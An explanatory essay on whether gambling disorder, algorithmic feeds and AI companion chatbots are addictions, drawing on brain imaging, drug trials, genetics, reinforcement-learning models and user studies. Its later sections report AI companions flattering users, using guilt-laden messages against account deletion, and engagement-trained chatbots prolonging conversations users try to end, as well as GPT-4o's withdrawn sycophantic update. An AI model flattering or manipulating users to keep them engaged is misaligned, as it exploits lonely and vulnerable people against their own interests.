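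According to Clark, some fMRI experiments found that gamblers' reward regions responded too weakly, while others found that they responded too strongly. The kind of reward may explain part of the disagreement. In one experiment, 18 men with gambling disorder worked harder for money than other men did but less hard for erotic pictures, and their striatum responded weakly to signs that such a picture was coming.

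Researchers in Turku, Finland, showed gambling, erotic and neutral videos to 13 people with gambling disorder and 16 healthy people. In *Striatal cue-reactivity and neurotransmitter function in gambling disorder* (2025), they report that gambling videos produced a stronger response in the gamblers' dorsal (upper) striatum, and that this response was related to the availability of opioid receptors. Drug users also react strongly to reminders of their drug. But a keen angler might react strongly to a fishing video, so comparing disordered gamblers with people who gamble just as often without trouble would be more informative.

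The PET results are harder to reconcile with the idea of a shared brain disorder. People addicted to stimulants, heroin, alcohol or nicotine tend to have fewer available D2 receptors in the striatum. *Multimodal neuroimaging of alcohol use*, a 2026 review, puts the reduction at about 20 percent in people with alcohol use disorder. Clark counted four independent PET studies that found no difference between gamblers and other people, although researchers had expected a similar reduction. One of these, by Clark's own group, compared only nine men with nine others. A study that small can easily miss a moderate difference, but four such results are harder to attribute to chance.

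Researchers can also use PET to measure how much dopamine the brain releases. They give volunteers amphetamine, which makes nerve cells release dopamine. The dopamine competes with the tracer for receptors, so a larger release weakens the tracer's signal. In this test, stimulant users and people recovering from alcohol use disorder release less dopamine than other people. But in one study, 12 men with gambling disorder released more than healthy men, and those with more severe symptoms released the most. The study was too small to establish a general rule.

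Clark's explanation for the receptor results is that drugs themselves reduce the number of available receptors. If so, the absence of this reduction in gamblers is no objection to classing gambling as an addiction. This is plausible, but two other findings in the same review count against it. Researchers have reported fewer available D2 receptors in people with a high body mass index and in a small group of men receiving treatment for internet addiction, and no drug explains either result. It seems more reasonable to conclude that D2 availability is a poor test of addiction, since it would class obesity as an addiction but not gambling.

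Differences in brain structure between gamblers and other people are small. The first two studies to compare their whole brains found no region where grey matter, the tissue that contains most nerve cell bodies, differed significantly. One of them also scanned heavy drinkers, who had widespread reductions. A later study that looked only at the striatum and the prefrontal cortex found more grey matter in gamblers.

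*Neurobiological correlates of gambling disorder* (Bellmunt Gil, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Turku, combined several kinds of scan and examined connections between brain regions. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope, it compared 20 older adults who had gambling disorder with 40 healthy people. The gamblers had weaker connections between a frontal region and the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum central to reward. Bellmunt Gil suggests that this may make it harder to stop gambling once an urge arises.

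The University of Turku's announcement, *Brain imaging study sheds light on neurobiological mechanisms of gambling addiction* (2026), presents the findings as support for the idea that gambling disorder "is not a matter of willpower". The scans can't establish that, because a person with little willpower presumably also has a brain that differs from other people's. Comparing two groups also can't show whether the weaker connections came before the gambling or resulted from it.

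### Gambling that begins with a prescription

The best evidence that dopamine can cause pathological gambling comes from people with Parkinson's disease. The disease kills cells that produce dopamine, which makes movement difficult. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Some of these patients develop a gambling problem.

Pirritano, Plastino and colleagues (2014) describe a likely mechanism in *Gambling Disorder during Dopamine Replacement Treatment in Parkinson's Disease*. Early Parkinson's disease mainly depletes dopamine in the dorsal striatum and leaves the ventral striatum, which is more concerned with motivation, relatively intact. A dose that restores movement may therefore overstimulate the circuits that drive a person to seek rewards, and may also make it harder to learn from losses.

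Monarch Initiative's *Gambling Disorder*, an entry in a database of disease mechanisms, summarises a study of 3,090 treated patients, of whom 5.0 percent had a gambling problem. Among patients who took a dopamine agonist, 17.1 percent had at least one impulse-control disorder, a category that included gambling, compared with 6.9 percent of those who did not take one. The patients were not randomly assigned to these drugs, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But Pirritano and colleagues cite reports that gambling symptoms partly or fully disappeared in 80 percent of patients who stopped the agonist, took much less of it or switched to another.

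This is stronger evidence than a scan, because gambling followed a change in dopamine stimulation and often lessened when doctors reversed the change. Something similar can happen in people without Parkinson's disease. Pirritano and colleagues describe a study of 166 people with a history of pathological gambling. Eight of them had developed the problem while taking aripiprazole, an antipsychotic that partially stimulates dopamine receptors, and improved when they stopped taking it.

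But the Parkinson's evidence isn't specific to gambling. The same drugs can cause compulsive shopping and hypersexuality, and DSM-5 classes neither as an addiction. The evidence also doesn't show that excess dopamine causes gambling problems in people who have never taken these drugs. It does suggest another link between gambling and drug addiction, since patients with a personal or family history of alcohol addiction are more likely to develop a gambling problem on the drugs.

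### Drugs that block opioid receptors

Doctors use naltrexone to treat alcohol and opioid addiction. It blocks the receptors that respond to heroin and to the brain's own opioids. Researchers think this indirectly reduces dopamine signalling in the reward system and so weakens cravings. If naltrexone also reduced gambling, that would suggest problem gambling shares a mechanism with alcohol and opioid addiction.

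Bissig and Mutschler (2026) report in *Off-label and investigational drugs in the treatment of gambling disorder* that the first placebo-controlled trial of naltrexone enrolled 83 people, who all took a placebo for the first week. The researchers then removed 22 people whose symptoms had already fallen by at least half. After 11 weeks of treatment, clinicians rated 75 percent of the naltrexone group as "much" or "very much" improved, against 24 percent of the placebo group. A second trial, with 77 people, also favoured naltrexone, but it admitted only people with at least a moderate urge to gamble.

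Later trials were less favourable. Naltrexone did no better than placebo among 52 gamblers who also had an alcohol disorder and were receiving cognitive behavioural therapy. It also did no better than placebo in a trial with about 100 gamblers who took it only when they felt the need, alongside psychological support. Therapy may have helped both the drug and placebo groups enough to hide a small effect of the drug. A nasal spray of naloxone, a shorter-acting opioid blocker, did no better than placebo either, though few participants used it as instructed.

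Two reviews that combined trials found a moderate but quite uncertain benefit from drug treatment. In 2022, Cochrane's *Pharmacological treatments for disordered and problem gambling* pooled trials of opioid blockers and found that they reduced symptom severity by 0.46 standard deviations more than placebo. (A standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically vary.) But there was no clear difference in how many people responded to treatment, and Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, rated the certainty of these results as low or very low.

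*Pharmacological management of gambling disorder* (Ioannidis, Del Giovane and colleagues, 2025) combined 16 trials with 977 participants and estimated a benefit of 0.86 standard deviations for nalmefene, a close relative of naltrexone, and 0.42 for naltrexone. The margin of error for naltrexone just included no effect. The odds of dropping out because of side effects were more than seven times as high with either drug as with placebo.

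No regulator has approved a drug for gambling disorder, but specialists in England can prescribe naltrexone for it. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence suggested a course of four to six months in its 2025 guidance, as quoted by the medical reference site GPnotebook.

Gamblers also tend to improve a lot on placebo. In a trial of the antidepressant sertraline, 74 percent of people on the drug responded, as did 72 percent of those on placebo. Bissig and Mutschler suspect that repeated detailed interviews about gambling work as a kind of therapy. A trial without a placebo group could therefore make an ineffective drug look effective.

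The sertraline trial's researchers took its failure as a sign that gambling disorder resembles an addiction more than it resembles obsessive-compulsive disorder, which such antidepressants help. The response to opioid blockers is somewhat better evidence for a link with addiction. In an analysis of two trials, the strongest predictor of a good response was a family history of alcohol disorder. But kleptomania, still classed as an impulse-control disorder, also responds to these drugs. A shared drug response suggests that two conditions have some biology in common, but it isn't enough to decide whether they belong in the same DSM-5 chapter.

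### Genes shared with alcohol dependence

Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other in their gambling more than fraternal twins do, genes are probably part of the reason. Researchers can also compare how well one twin's gambling predicts the other's drinking in identical and fraternal pairs, and so estimate how much of the genetic risk the two problems share.

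Petry describes two analyses relevant to the 2013 decision. Seth Eisen and colleagues studied 6,718 men from a registry of American twins who had served in the Vietnam era. Familial factors, which include both inheritance and shared childhood experiences, explained 62 percent of the differences in the men's risk of pathological gambling. People sometimes misquote such figures as the share due to genes alone. Wendy Slutske and colleagues then estimated that 12 to 20 percent of the genetic risk for disordered gambling was shared with alcohol dependence.

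At least 80 percent of the genetic risk for gambling was separate from the risk for alcohol dependence. Bissig and Mutschler cite twin research in which shared genes accounted for up to two thirds of the overlap between gambling and alcohol disorders. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Genes may be the main reason some people have both problems, even though most of the genetic risk for gambling is unrelated to alcohol.

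Studies that examine DNA directly are much further along for drugs than for gambling. *The genetic landscape of substance use disorders* describes an analysis of more than a million people that covered alcohol, tobacco, cannabis and opioid disorders. It found a general genetic risk for addiction and 19 significant genetic variants, the strongest of them near the gene for the D2 receptor. The analysis did not include gambling. When Deng, Belisario and colleagues (2025) reviewed the subject in *Externalizing as a common genetic influence*, studies of disordered gambling that searched the whole genome had found no significant variants.

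Deng and colleagues approached the problem indirectly, with a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. This score measures a genetic tendency towards "externalizing", which includes impulsive and risky behaviour. Earlier researchers had derived the score from seven traits, among them attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, cannabis use and number of sexual partners. Deng and colleagues calculated it for up to 4,995 young people in a British study that has followed them since birth.

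People with higher scores tended to report more substance use and gambling, and the score was also related to eating behaviour and internet use. But it explained at most 4.7 percent of the variation in any measure of substance use, 1.5 percent for gambling, 1.0 percent for internet use and 0.7 percent for eating. The internet questions were mostly about how much time people spent on activities such as socialising or gaming, rather than whether they had lost control. The results suggest that a genetic tendency to act on impulse slightly raises the chance of many behaviours. Like the overlaps in surveys, they do little to show which of those behaviours are addictions.

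### Less money now or more later

Impulsiveness also appears in laboratory tests. One of the most common tests measures delay discounting, which is how quickly a reward loses value to someone as the wait for it grows. Participants choose between, say, $40 today and $200 in six months, and researchers vary the amounts and delays to find when a participant finds the two equally attractive.

*Delay Discounting in Established and Proposed Behavioral Addictions* combined 78 studies. On average, people with gambling disorder discounted delayed rewards 0.82 standard deviations more steeply than people without it. If scores follow a bell curve, about 79 percent of people with the disorder would discount more steeply than the average person without it. The difference for internet gaming disorder was 0.89, but it fell to between 0.5 and 0.6 when the researchers left out one unusual study. For problematic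 internet or smartphone use, it was 0.16, small enough to be due to chance.

Steep discounting of delayed rewards is one of the clearer similarities between gamblers and drug users, though it is also common in other psychiatric disorders. It may be a cause of gambling problems rather than an effect. Clark cites studies that followed children from as young as three and found that those with poor self-control were more likely to develop problems with gambling, alcohol and other drugs later. Poor self-control would explain why the same people are at risk of several problems, but many impulsive people develop none of them.

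Other tests of impulsiveness give a less clear result. *Similarities and differences among Internet gaming disorder, gambling disorder and alcohol use disorder* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2014) compared 15 male patients with each condition and 15 healthy men. On an impulsiveness questionnaire, the gaming and alcohol patients scored 73 and 74 on average, while the gamblers scored 55 and the healthy men 57. The gamblers did worst on a different test, which required noticing and adjusting to a rule change. On the questionnaire, then, gaming patients resembled alcohol patients more closely than gamblers did, even though DSM-5 puts gambling, not gaming, in the same chapter as alcohol. With 15 men in each group, this could easily be due to chance, but it illustrates how much the resemblance depends on the test used.

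### Gaming, feeds and AI companions

Gaming has the same kinds of biological evidence as gambling, but less of it. In an early PET study, healthy people released dopamine while playing a simple video game, as expected during an enjoyable activity. Pictures from games also trigger a brain response in people with gaming problems, as gambling scenes do in gamblers.

Researchers have recently used PET to estimate the density of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. *Synaptic changes in psychiatric and neurological disorders* reviews three such studies, which found lower density in people with gaming disorder, cocaine use disorder and cannabis use disorder. The affected regions were mostly different, which weakens the case for a common mark of addiction. Only the anterior cingulate cortex was affected in more than one study, in cocaine users and gamers. Density was lower in people who gamed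 more but higher in people who used more cocaine.

The closest evidence here on feeds comes from studies of internet and smartphone use, with a weak result for delay discounting and a small genetic association. Neither result isolates social media or distinguishes algorithmic feeds from those that show friends' posts in order.

The case for an addiction to AI companions still rests mainly on forum posts and questionnaires. Brain scans could add to it, but only with the right comparison. If a tender message from a chatbot activated a user's striatum, that would show he found it rewarding, as he might find a tender message from his wife. A more useful study would compare people who have repeatedly failed to quit with people who use companions just as much without trouble, and scan both groups again as their habits change. Clark called for this kind of research on gamblers in 2014, to find out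 what changes in the brain around the time gambling becomes compulsive.

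## How gambling machines, feeds and AI companions hold attention

A drug acts directly on the brain, but a slot machine affects people only through pictures, sounds and money. Researchers use a theory of learning from computer science to explain how gambling can still be addictive. The theory is fairly specific about which patterns of reward keep people coming back, so researchers can also use it to check how closely feeds and AI companions resemble slot machines.

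### Learning from surprises

The theory's central idea is prediction error, which is the difference between the reward someone gets and the reward they expected:

prediction error = reward − expected reward

The neuroscientist David Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, illustrates prediction error with a soda machine. If you pay for one soda and get two, the error is positive and you become more willing to use the machine. If you get nothing, the error is negative and you become less willing. If you get the one soda you paid for, the error is zero, so you still enjoy the drink but learn nothing new about the machine. After each attempt, you adjust your expectation by a fraction of the error.

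In the early 1990s Wolfram Schultz's team found that dopamine cells in monkeys fired when the animals got fruit juice unexpectedly. Once a signal reliably came before the juice, the cells fired at the signal and no longer at the juice. Prediction errors, the differences between expected and actual rewards, would follow the same pattern, so many neuroscientists think that dopamine carries them. But this can't fully explain addiction. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* cites mice without dopamine that still came to prefer cocaine.

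Suppose a bet costs 1 unit and pays 10 units with a probability of 0.09. The average payout is 0.9, so the player loses 0.1 units per bet in the long run. With experience, the player's expectation settles at around 0.9. But each bet pays either 10 or nothing, so a win gives an error of 10 − 0.9 = +9.1 and a loss gives an error of 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. These errors continue however long the player plays, whereas if the machine paid exactly 0.9 every time, the error would soon fall to zero.

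These surprises cancel out over time, because the wins are ten times as surprising as the losses but about a tenth as common. They therefore don't make the game seem better than it is on average, but they can for a while after a win. If the player shifts his expectation by a tenth of each error, a win raises it from 0.9 to 1.81, which is more than the bet's cost of 1. It then takes six losses in a row to bring his expectation back below 1.

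### Why a drug is different

With a drug, the prediction error may never go away. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), Redish proposed that a drug that directly raises dopamine produces the signal for "better than expected" even when the user knows exactly what to expect. In his computer model, the prediction error included a small dopamine surge that no change in expectation could cancel. One simulation gave the drug an ordinary reward of 1 and a surge of 0.025. Simulated users learned to expect the reward, but the surge made the drug seem slightly more valuable after every dose. With experience, they therefore became more likely to choose it over other rewards, and rising costs deterred them less than they did for natural rewards.

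Redish did not think a drug's value really rises without limit, because the body adapts to drugs. Tests of his model have had mixed results. In one, rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine. Researchers then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Under the model, the remaining lever should still have gained value, since any dose produces a surge, but the rats' behaviour did not fit this prediction.

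Other experiments tested the model using blocking. If a light already predicts food, an animal learns little about a tone that researchers add later, because the food is no longer a surprise. If a drug always produces a prediction error, rats should learn about the tone even when the light already predicts the drug. They didn't in the first tests. In a later test with nicotine, only the minority of rats that responded most strongly to the drug did. All of these rats showed normal blocking with food. The model may therefore describe a vulnerable minority rather than everyone who takes a drug.

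Clark points out that this account implies only drugs can be addictive. To explain gambling addiction, the account must include another reason why expectations stay too high.

### Early wins and explained losses

Redish and colleagues adapted the theory to gambling in *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* (2007). They began with the fact that an animal gradually stops working for a reward that no longer comes, but starts again far more readily than it would if it had simply unlearned the connection. Instead, it seems to have learned to distinguish a situation in which pressing a lever brings a reward from one in which it doesn't.

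In this model, a gambler learns from a win that a situation is valuable, but after a loss he may decide that he was in a different situation. He might conclude that the machine had gone cold, or that he should have trusted his first choice. The loss then doesn't weaken his belief that he can win. Gambling researchers call explaining away losses in this way hindsight bias.

Dismissing a few losses can make a losing game look profitable. In 100 bets on the example game, a player can expect 9 wins, worth 90 units in total, and 91 losses. If he dismisses 11 of the losses as not really counting, he remembers 89 bets that paid 90 units, a small profit.

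A large early win gives such a player a high expectation to defend. Clark cites a study in which 26 percent of people with gambling disorder reported a big win the first time they gambled, averaging $620. But they were looking back after years of gambling, and the figure means little unless we know how many gamblers without the disorder also started with a win. Nearly three quarters of the group reported no such win, so one clearly isn't necessary for the disorder to develop. *Nonhuman gamblers*, a review of gambling research on animals and computer models, also notes that experiments have raised doubts about how strong the effect is.

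### What slot machines add

Slot machines seem to be particularly risky. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) cites studies in which people who played gambling machines sought treatment sooner after starting to gamble than people who gambled in other ways. But the machines attract more people with depression, so some of the difference may be due to the players rather than the machines. Evidence about particular features is more useful because researchers can change one feature at a time.

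Slot machines pay on a variable-ratio schedule, so a win comes after an unpredictable number of plays. People and animals persist longer without a reward if they are used to getting it only some of the time. Someone whose soda machine has always worked will give up after one or two failures. In a game where 20 bets in a row have a 15 percent chance of containing no win, a gambler has no good way to tell a bad run from a machine that will never pay. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* reports that frequent gamblers took longer than recreational gamblers to stop responding once rewards ended, though it calls this evidence sparse.

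Unpredictable rewards are too common to be the whole explanation. Anglers and birdwatchers don't know when their next success will come either, but few of them ruin their families through their hobby. Gambling adds outcomes that depend mostly or entirely on chance, and features that make the role of chance hard to recognise.

Some of these features encourage an illusion of control. People bet more confidently when they choose their own lottery numbers or throw the dice themselves, although neither improves their odds. Clark also describes an experiment in which people with gambling disorder overestimated their control over a random outcome more than healthy people did. A related mistake is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that black is more likely after several reds at roulette.

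Near misses may strengthen the illusion of control. A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon on a machine that pays for three cherries. In football or archery, a shot that nearly succeeds is a sign of improving skill, but a near miss on a slot machine has no bearing on the next spin. Some makers weight the reels so that jackpot symbols stop just above or below the winning line more often than they would by chance.

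Barton and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, most of them on near misses. Players generally disliked near misses more than ordinary losses, but were more eager to continue after a near miss. In 10 of the 11 studies that measured sweating, a sign of arousal, near misses produced a strong response.

Whether near misses keep people playing is much less certain. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, found serious problems in the most frequently cited studies. In one, players saw near misses on 15, 30 or 45 percent of spins. After the wins stopped, the groups made an average of 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 further bets, respectively. The results varied so widely that a few very persistent players could have raised the 30 percent group's average, and the near misses had stopped along with the wins. Both problems weaken the conclusion, which many textbook accounts would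 draw, that 30 percent is the most effective rate. In another study, a near miss came before every win during the first part of the game, and signalled a 75 percent chance of winning on the next spin, which is nothing like a real slot machine.

Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own experiments with pigeons and people, and near misses did not make either group play longer than clear misses did. FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies, describes an experiment with scratch cards in which near misses increased the urge to gamble but not the number of cards people bought. A feature can therefore excite people and make them want to go on without changing what they do, so a report that a notification or a chatbot's message produces a craving does not by itself show that it changes behaviour.

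The evidence on losses disguised as wins is stronger, at least for their effect on beliefs. Modern machines let a player bet on many lines at once. In an example from Barton and colleagues, a player bets 75 credits across 15 lines and gets 30 back. She has lost 45 credits, but the machine plays the lights and sounds of a win. In *"Losses disguised as wins" in electronic gambling machines contribute to win overestimation* (2023), Myles, Bennett and colleagues randomly assigned 940 people to watch one of two short videos of slot machine play. Both contained two real wins, and one also contained three disguised losses. People who saw the disguised losses estimated 3.02 real wins on average, compared with 2.14 in the other group. The experiment didn't show that they would gamble more as a result, but a player who overestimates her wins will find it harder to learn that the game is a bad one.

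Speed also matters simply because people lose more when they bet more often. At the odds in the example, someone who bets 1 unit on a twice-weekly lottery loses about 10 units a year. Someone who bets 1 unit every five seconds on a machine loses about 72 units an hour.

Speed may also make it harder to stop. Harris and Griffiths (2017), in *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling*, reviewed 11 studies and found that players generally preferred faster games and were more excited by them, but the effects on behaviour were inconsistent. In a Danish laboratory, 9 of 15 pathological gamblers kept playing a game with two-second spins until the researchers told them to stop, compared with 1 of 15 other gamblers. However, the pathological gamblers also played for longer when spins took three seconds. Researchers observed 779 gamblers in Australian venues and found that slowing spins from 3.5 to 5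 seconds made little difference to how long people played or how much they lost, perhaps because the change was too small to matter.

### The products side by side

The table compares slot machines with feeds and AI companions on the features that might explain their hold on users.

| Feature | Slot machine | Feed | AI companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user risks | Money on every spin | Time, and social standing for those who post | Time and private disclosures |
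| When rewards come | Unpredictably, at odds the maker sets | Unpredictably, but more often as the algorithm learns the user's tastes | Usually with every reply |
| Near misses | Common | No clear counterpart | No clear counterpart |
| Disguised losses | Common on multi-line machines | No clear counterpart | No clear counterpart |
| Beliefs that may sustain use | "I can influence the result" | "I know what the algorithm likes" | "It cares about me" |
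| Natural stopping points | Running out of money | Few | Few |
| What brings users back | Hope of a win, chasing losses | Notifications, fear of missing something | Messages, shared history, affection |

### Feeds have no stake

People often compare swiping through a feed to pulling the lever of a slot machine, with some reason, because the next video may be dull or delightful and finding out takes less than a second. An endless feed also removes the point where a reader would once have decided whether to carry on. Harris and Griffiths describe experiments in which a forced five-second pause between bets stopped problem gamblers from playing longer than other people. The pause may have given them time to think or just made the game less fun, and a pause in a feed could work in either way.

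Notifications work like the signal before the monkeys' juice. Once a buzz has come before enough interesting messages, the buzz itself becomes exciting. Clark makes a related point about online games, which continue while players are away and so give them a reason to keep checking. The same is true of any feed where friends may be posting or replying.

But a viewer has no money at stake on each video. He loses the same ten seconds whether the video is good or bad, and he can't win them back by watching another. He therefore has no reason to chase his losses, as many people with gambling disorder do; chasing is among the disorder's most common symptoms. A feed company also doesn't benefit from bad videos the way a casino benefits from losing spins, and it would usually prefer users to like every video. Feeds are unpredictable partly because their algorithms fail to predict what the user wants,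 so they should become less unpredictable as the algorithms improve.

Posting is more like gambling. A post may bring hundreds of likes, silence or ridicule, and the writer may develop theories about the best hour to post or the words the algorithm promotes. Some of these theories will be right, though, because writing a popular post takes skill. Clark notes the same difference between gambling and video games, which also have unpredictable rewards but allow players to improve.

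Research on habits offers a better theoretical case for compulsive use of feeds, because it doesn't depend on the user staking anything. Redish describes experiments in which rats learn to press a lever for food, and researchers then make the food repulsive by pairing it with nausea. Rats with little training stop pressing, but rats with a lot of training continue, apparently because the action has become automatic. Someone who opens an app dozens of times a day without wanting anything from it may be doing something similar. However, habit alone isn't addiction, since people also lock their doors and brush their teeth without thinking.

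### Companions give reliable rewards

An AI companion is available at any hour and, unlike a slot machine or a feed, remembers what the user said last week and expresses affection. It also tends to agree with and praise the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Rijo (2026) adds in *Explaining companion chatbot*, an advertising trade article, that companions raise subjects unprompted. According to court documents Rijo cites, Character.AI used typing indicators, hesitations such as "um", and pauses like those of a person composing a message. These features make it easier to feel that someone is there but don't improve the answers.

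Some companies also make it emotionally harder to leave. Shen and colleagues quote the message that Character.AI showed to users who tried to delete their accounts, warning that they would lose "the love that we shared". Such messages appeal to attachment rather than to the hope of a lucky result, though it takes experiments to show whether they change what users do.

Some parts of using an AI companion resemble playing a slot machine. The same message can get a different reply each time, and a user writing a story can ask for another version of a reply, hoping for a better one. Shen and colleagues cite earlier researchers who named this variability as a possible cause of addictive use, along with empathetic and agreeable replies, notifications and the instant appearance of text.

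Still, chatbot users easily get exactly what they ask for, which Shen and colleagues call the "AI Genie", and this is the opposite of a gamble. A lonely person who always gets a kind reply will soon expect it, so the reply will stop producing a prediction error. He may still value the chatbot highly, as people go on buying soda from a machine that works. Prediction-error theory can explain how he learned to turn to the chatbot, but the ongoing surprises that a gambler gets can't be what keeps him there.

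Attachment and relief from loneliness are more plausible explanations for how AI companions hold attention. Dagnino and colleagues found that emotional dependence on AI was associated with loneliness, an anxious style of attachment to other people, and a view of the AI as warm, reliable and available. Slot machines, by contrast, pay out unpredictably. These findings come mostly from one-off surveys, which can't establish cause and effect, but they fit the grief Replika users felt over losing erotic roleplay, which a gambler is unlikely to feel over losing a favourite machine.

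Companion use can still resemble gambling. In a theory that Clark describes, people develop gambling disorder by different routes. Some are highly impulsive, some learn the habit through experiences such as an early big win, and others gamble mainly to relieve depression or anxiety. People who turn to a chatbot whenever they feel lonely may have a good deal in common with that last group, but they would need different help. Making a chatbot's replies more predictable would do nothing for someone who values its predictability.

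### How many activities could be addictive?

Clark suggested that only a limited number of activities may be addictive. If gambling attracts people through uncertainty and mistaken beliefs about chance, activities without these features may not be addictive. He thought video games had several such features, but he saw no clear sign that overeating involved similar mistakes about chance, and he thought there was too little evidence to judge shopping. By this standard, feeds are a borderline case and AI companions are a poor fit.

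In later work, Redish argues instead that addiction is a symptom with many possible causes, any of which can lead a person to keep making harmful choices. These causes include a drug's dopamine surge, rigid habits, false beliefs about consequences and a strong preference for immediate rewards. On this view, an AI companion could become addictive even without the features that make gambling addictive.

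Clark's suggestion is limited because he derived the list of ingredients from one behavioural addiction, so it isn't surprising that gambling fits it best. Redish's list of causes, by contrast, excludes very little, because almost any bad habit involves a preference for immediate rewards or a false belief about consequences. He relies on the amount of harm to decide which cases need treatment, and he accepts that this decision is partly society's choice.

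### Features that nobody designed

Slot machine makers keep design documents that set out the odds and the weighting of the reels. Barton and colleagues describe research on these documents, which showed that some machines produced far more near misses than chance would. A feed or chatbot, however, can acquire features that hold users' attention without anyone writing them down or even thinking of them.

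For each post a typical feed could show, a model estimates how likely the user is to watch, like, share or reply. The system combines these estimates into a score and puts the highest-scoring posts first. It then compares what the user did with the prediction and adjusts the model. The system is therefore also learning from prediction error, with the user's attention as the reward. If posts that make people angry hold them for 35 seconds and calm posts hold them for 20, a system that maximises viewing time will show more of the angry ones, even if no engineer intended it to.

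Chatbots can pick up behaviours in the same way. Suppose a user says good night. The chatbot can say good night back, which ends the conversation, or it can say that it has been thinking about what the user said about her sister. If 30 percent of users answer the second reply and go on to send ten more messages, that reply adds an average of three messages, while the goodbye adds none. A company that trains its chatbot to produce longer conversations, or that tests several versions and keeps the one with the most activity, will end up with a chatbot that prolongs conversations users are trying to end.

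In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too agreeable. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. These ratings measure approval rather than time spent, but the case shows that training on users' preferences can help produce flattery the developer did not intend.

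Measures such as viewing time don't distinguish someone who is enjoying himself from someone who wants to stop but can't. A company could instead reward its system when users say a week later that their time was well spent, and the same process would then favour different features. But it has commercial reasons not to. Rijo reports that fewer than 5 percent of companion app users pay for a subscription, which pushes companies towards advertising, and advertising generally earns more from users who stay longer. Even if a company didn't intend a particular feature, it chose the measure that produced it and can usually find out what its system has learned to do.

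Online betting combines this kind of optimisation with real money. Betting companies record every bet a customer makes, including the time, the amount and what the customer does after losing. They can use AI to decide from these records which customers to send an offer, what to offer and when to send it.

Suppose a company can send a free £10 bet to one of two customers. One bets £20 every Saturday and would do so without the offer. The other has just lost heavily and stopped, but would come back and stake £200 if he got a free bet that evening. A model trained to increase the amount customers stake will select the second customer. It can do this from the records of enough past customers who behaved as he did, without any concept of chasing losses. The company could use the same records to recognise that he is in trouble and leave him alone, but only if it trains the model to do so.

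## Experiments and usage data on AI companions and feeds

Surveys alone can't show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots, a problem known as self-selection. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or not. The groups then start out alike on average, so any later difference in loneliness is probably due to the chatbot.

More use, worse well-being and addiction are different outcomes. A feature can make people use a product for longer without making them unhappy, and people can become a little unhappier because of a product while still controlling their use. To show addiction, a study would have to find that people had trouble stopping and came to serious harm. Most of the studies below measured something milder.

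### Following companion users over time

For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Yutong Zhang and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and 244 of them also donated their chats. The study became a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, heavy users with small social networks tended to have low well-being, especially if they had come to the app for companionship. Users who were more willing to share sensitive information with a chatbot also tended to have low well-being.

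The finding on disclosure was surprising because confiding in other people usually goes with higher well-being. The researchers suspect the difference arises partly because a chatbot has no life of its own to confide in return. But people with serious troubles also have more to confide, which could explain the finding too. Some heavy users did well, particularly those who were proud of their use or found it meaningful.

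The team then followed Character.AI users for about a year in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveying 1,182 people at the start and 439 of them again at the end. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and those who were using it intensively by then spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. The links were weak, though, and intensive use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being later. The second survey measured app use, time with other people and well-being at the same time, so some people may have turned to the app because they had lost friends during the year.

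About a quarter of the people who answered again (108 of 439) had stopped using Character.AI, though some of them may have struggled to quit.

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn found signs that loneliness and chatbot use each increase the other. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* they followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When people used chatbots more for company, they later felt more emotionally isolated, but that result came from a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, while chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. Folk warned 404 Media against calling this a "spiral", since other changes in people's lives could make them both lonelier and more inclined to use chatbots.

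### Trials that give people a chatbot

The main trial with a positive result is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues. Participants talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week and rated their loneliness before and after each conversation. They were less lonely afterwards, and they had underestimated how much the chatbot would help. But the benefit of each conversation shrank over the week. Loneliness also fell gradually among people who only answered daily questions about how they felt, perhaps because the questions made them feel cared for.

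Feeling better right after a conversation is a benefit, but it may not last. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues tested this with 296 first-term university students (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Every day for two weeks, the students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam or wrote one sentence in a journal. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it than after journaling. But at the end of the two weeks, only those who had texted another student were less lonely. Dunn, the senior author, points out that students have many chances to meet people, and that a companion might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person.

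Chatting with the companion app Replika had no significant effect on users' loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends in a 21-day trial. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day.

Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants four weeks later whether they had carried on without being paid. Of the 65 people in each group who replied, 40 had gone on playing the word games and 14 had gone on using Replika. When they replied, 26 were still playing and 6 were still using Replika. Replika was therefore less habit-forming than word games for people who had not sought out a companion. People who download such an app because they want a companion may respond differently.

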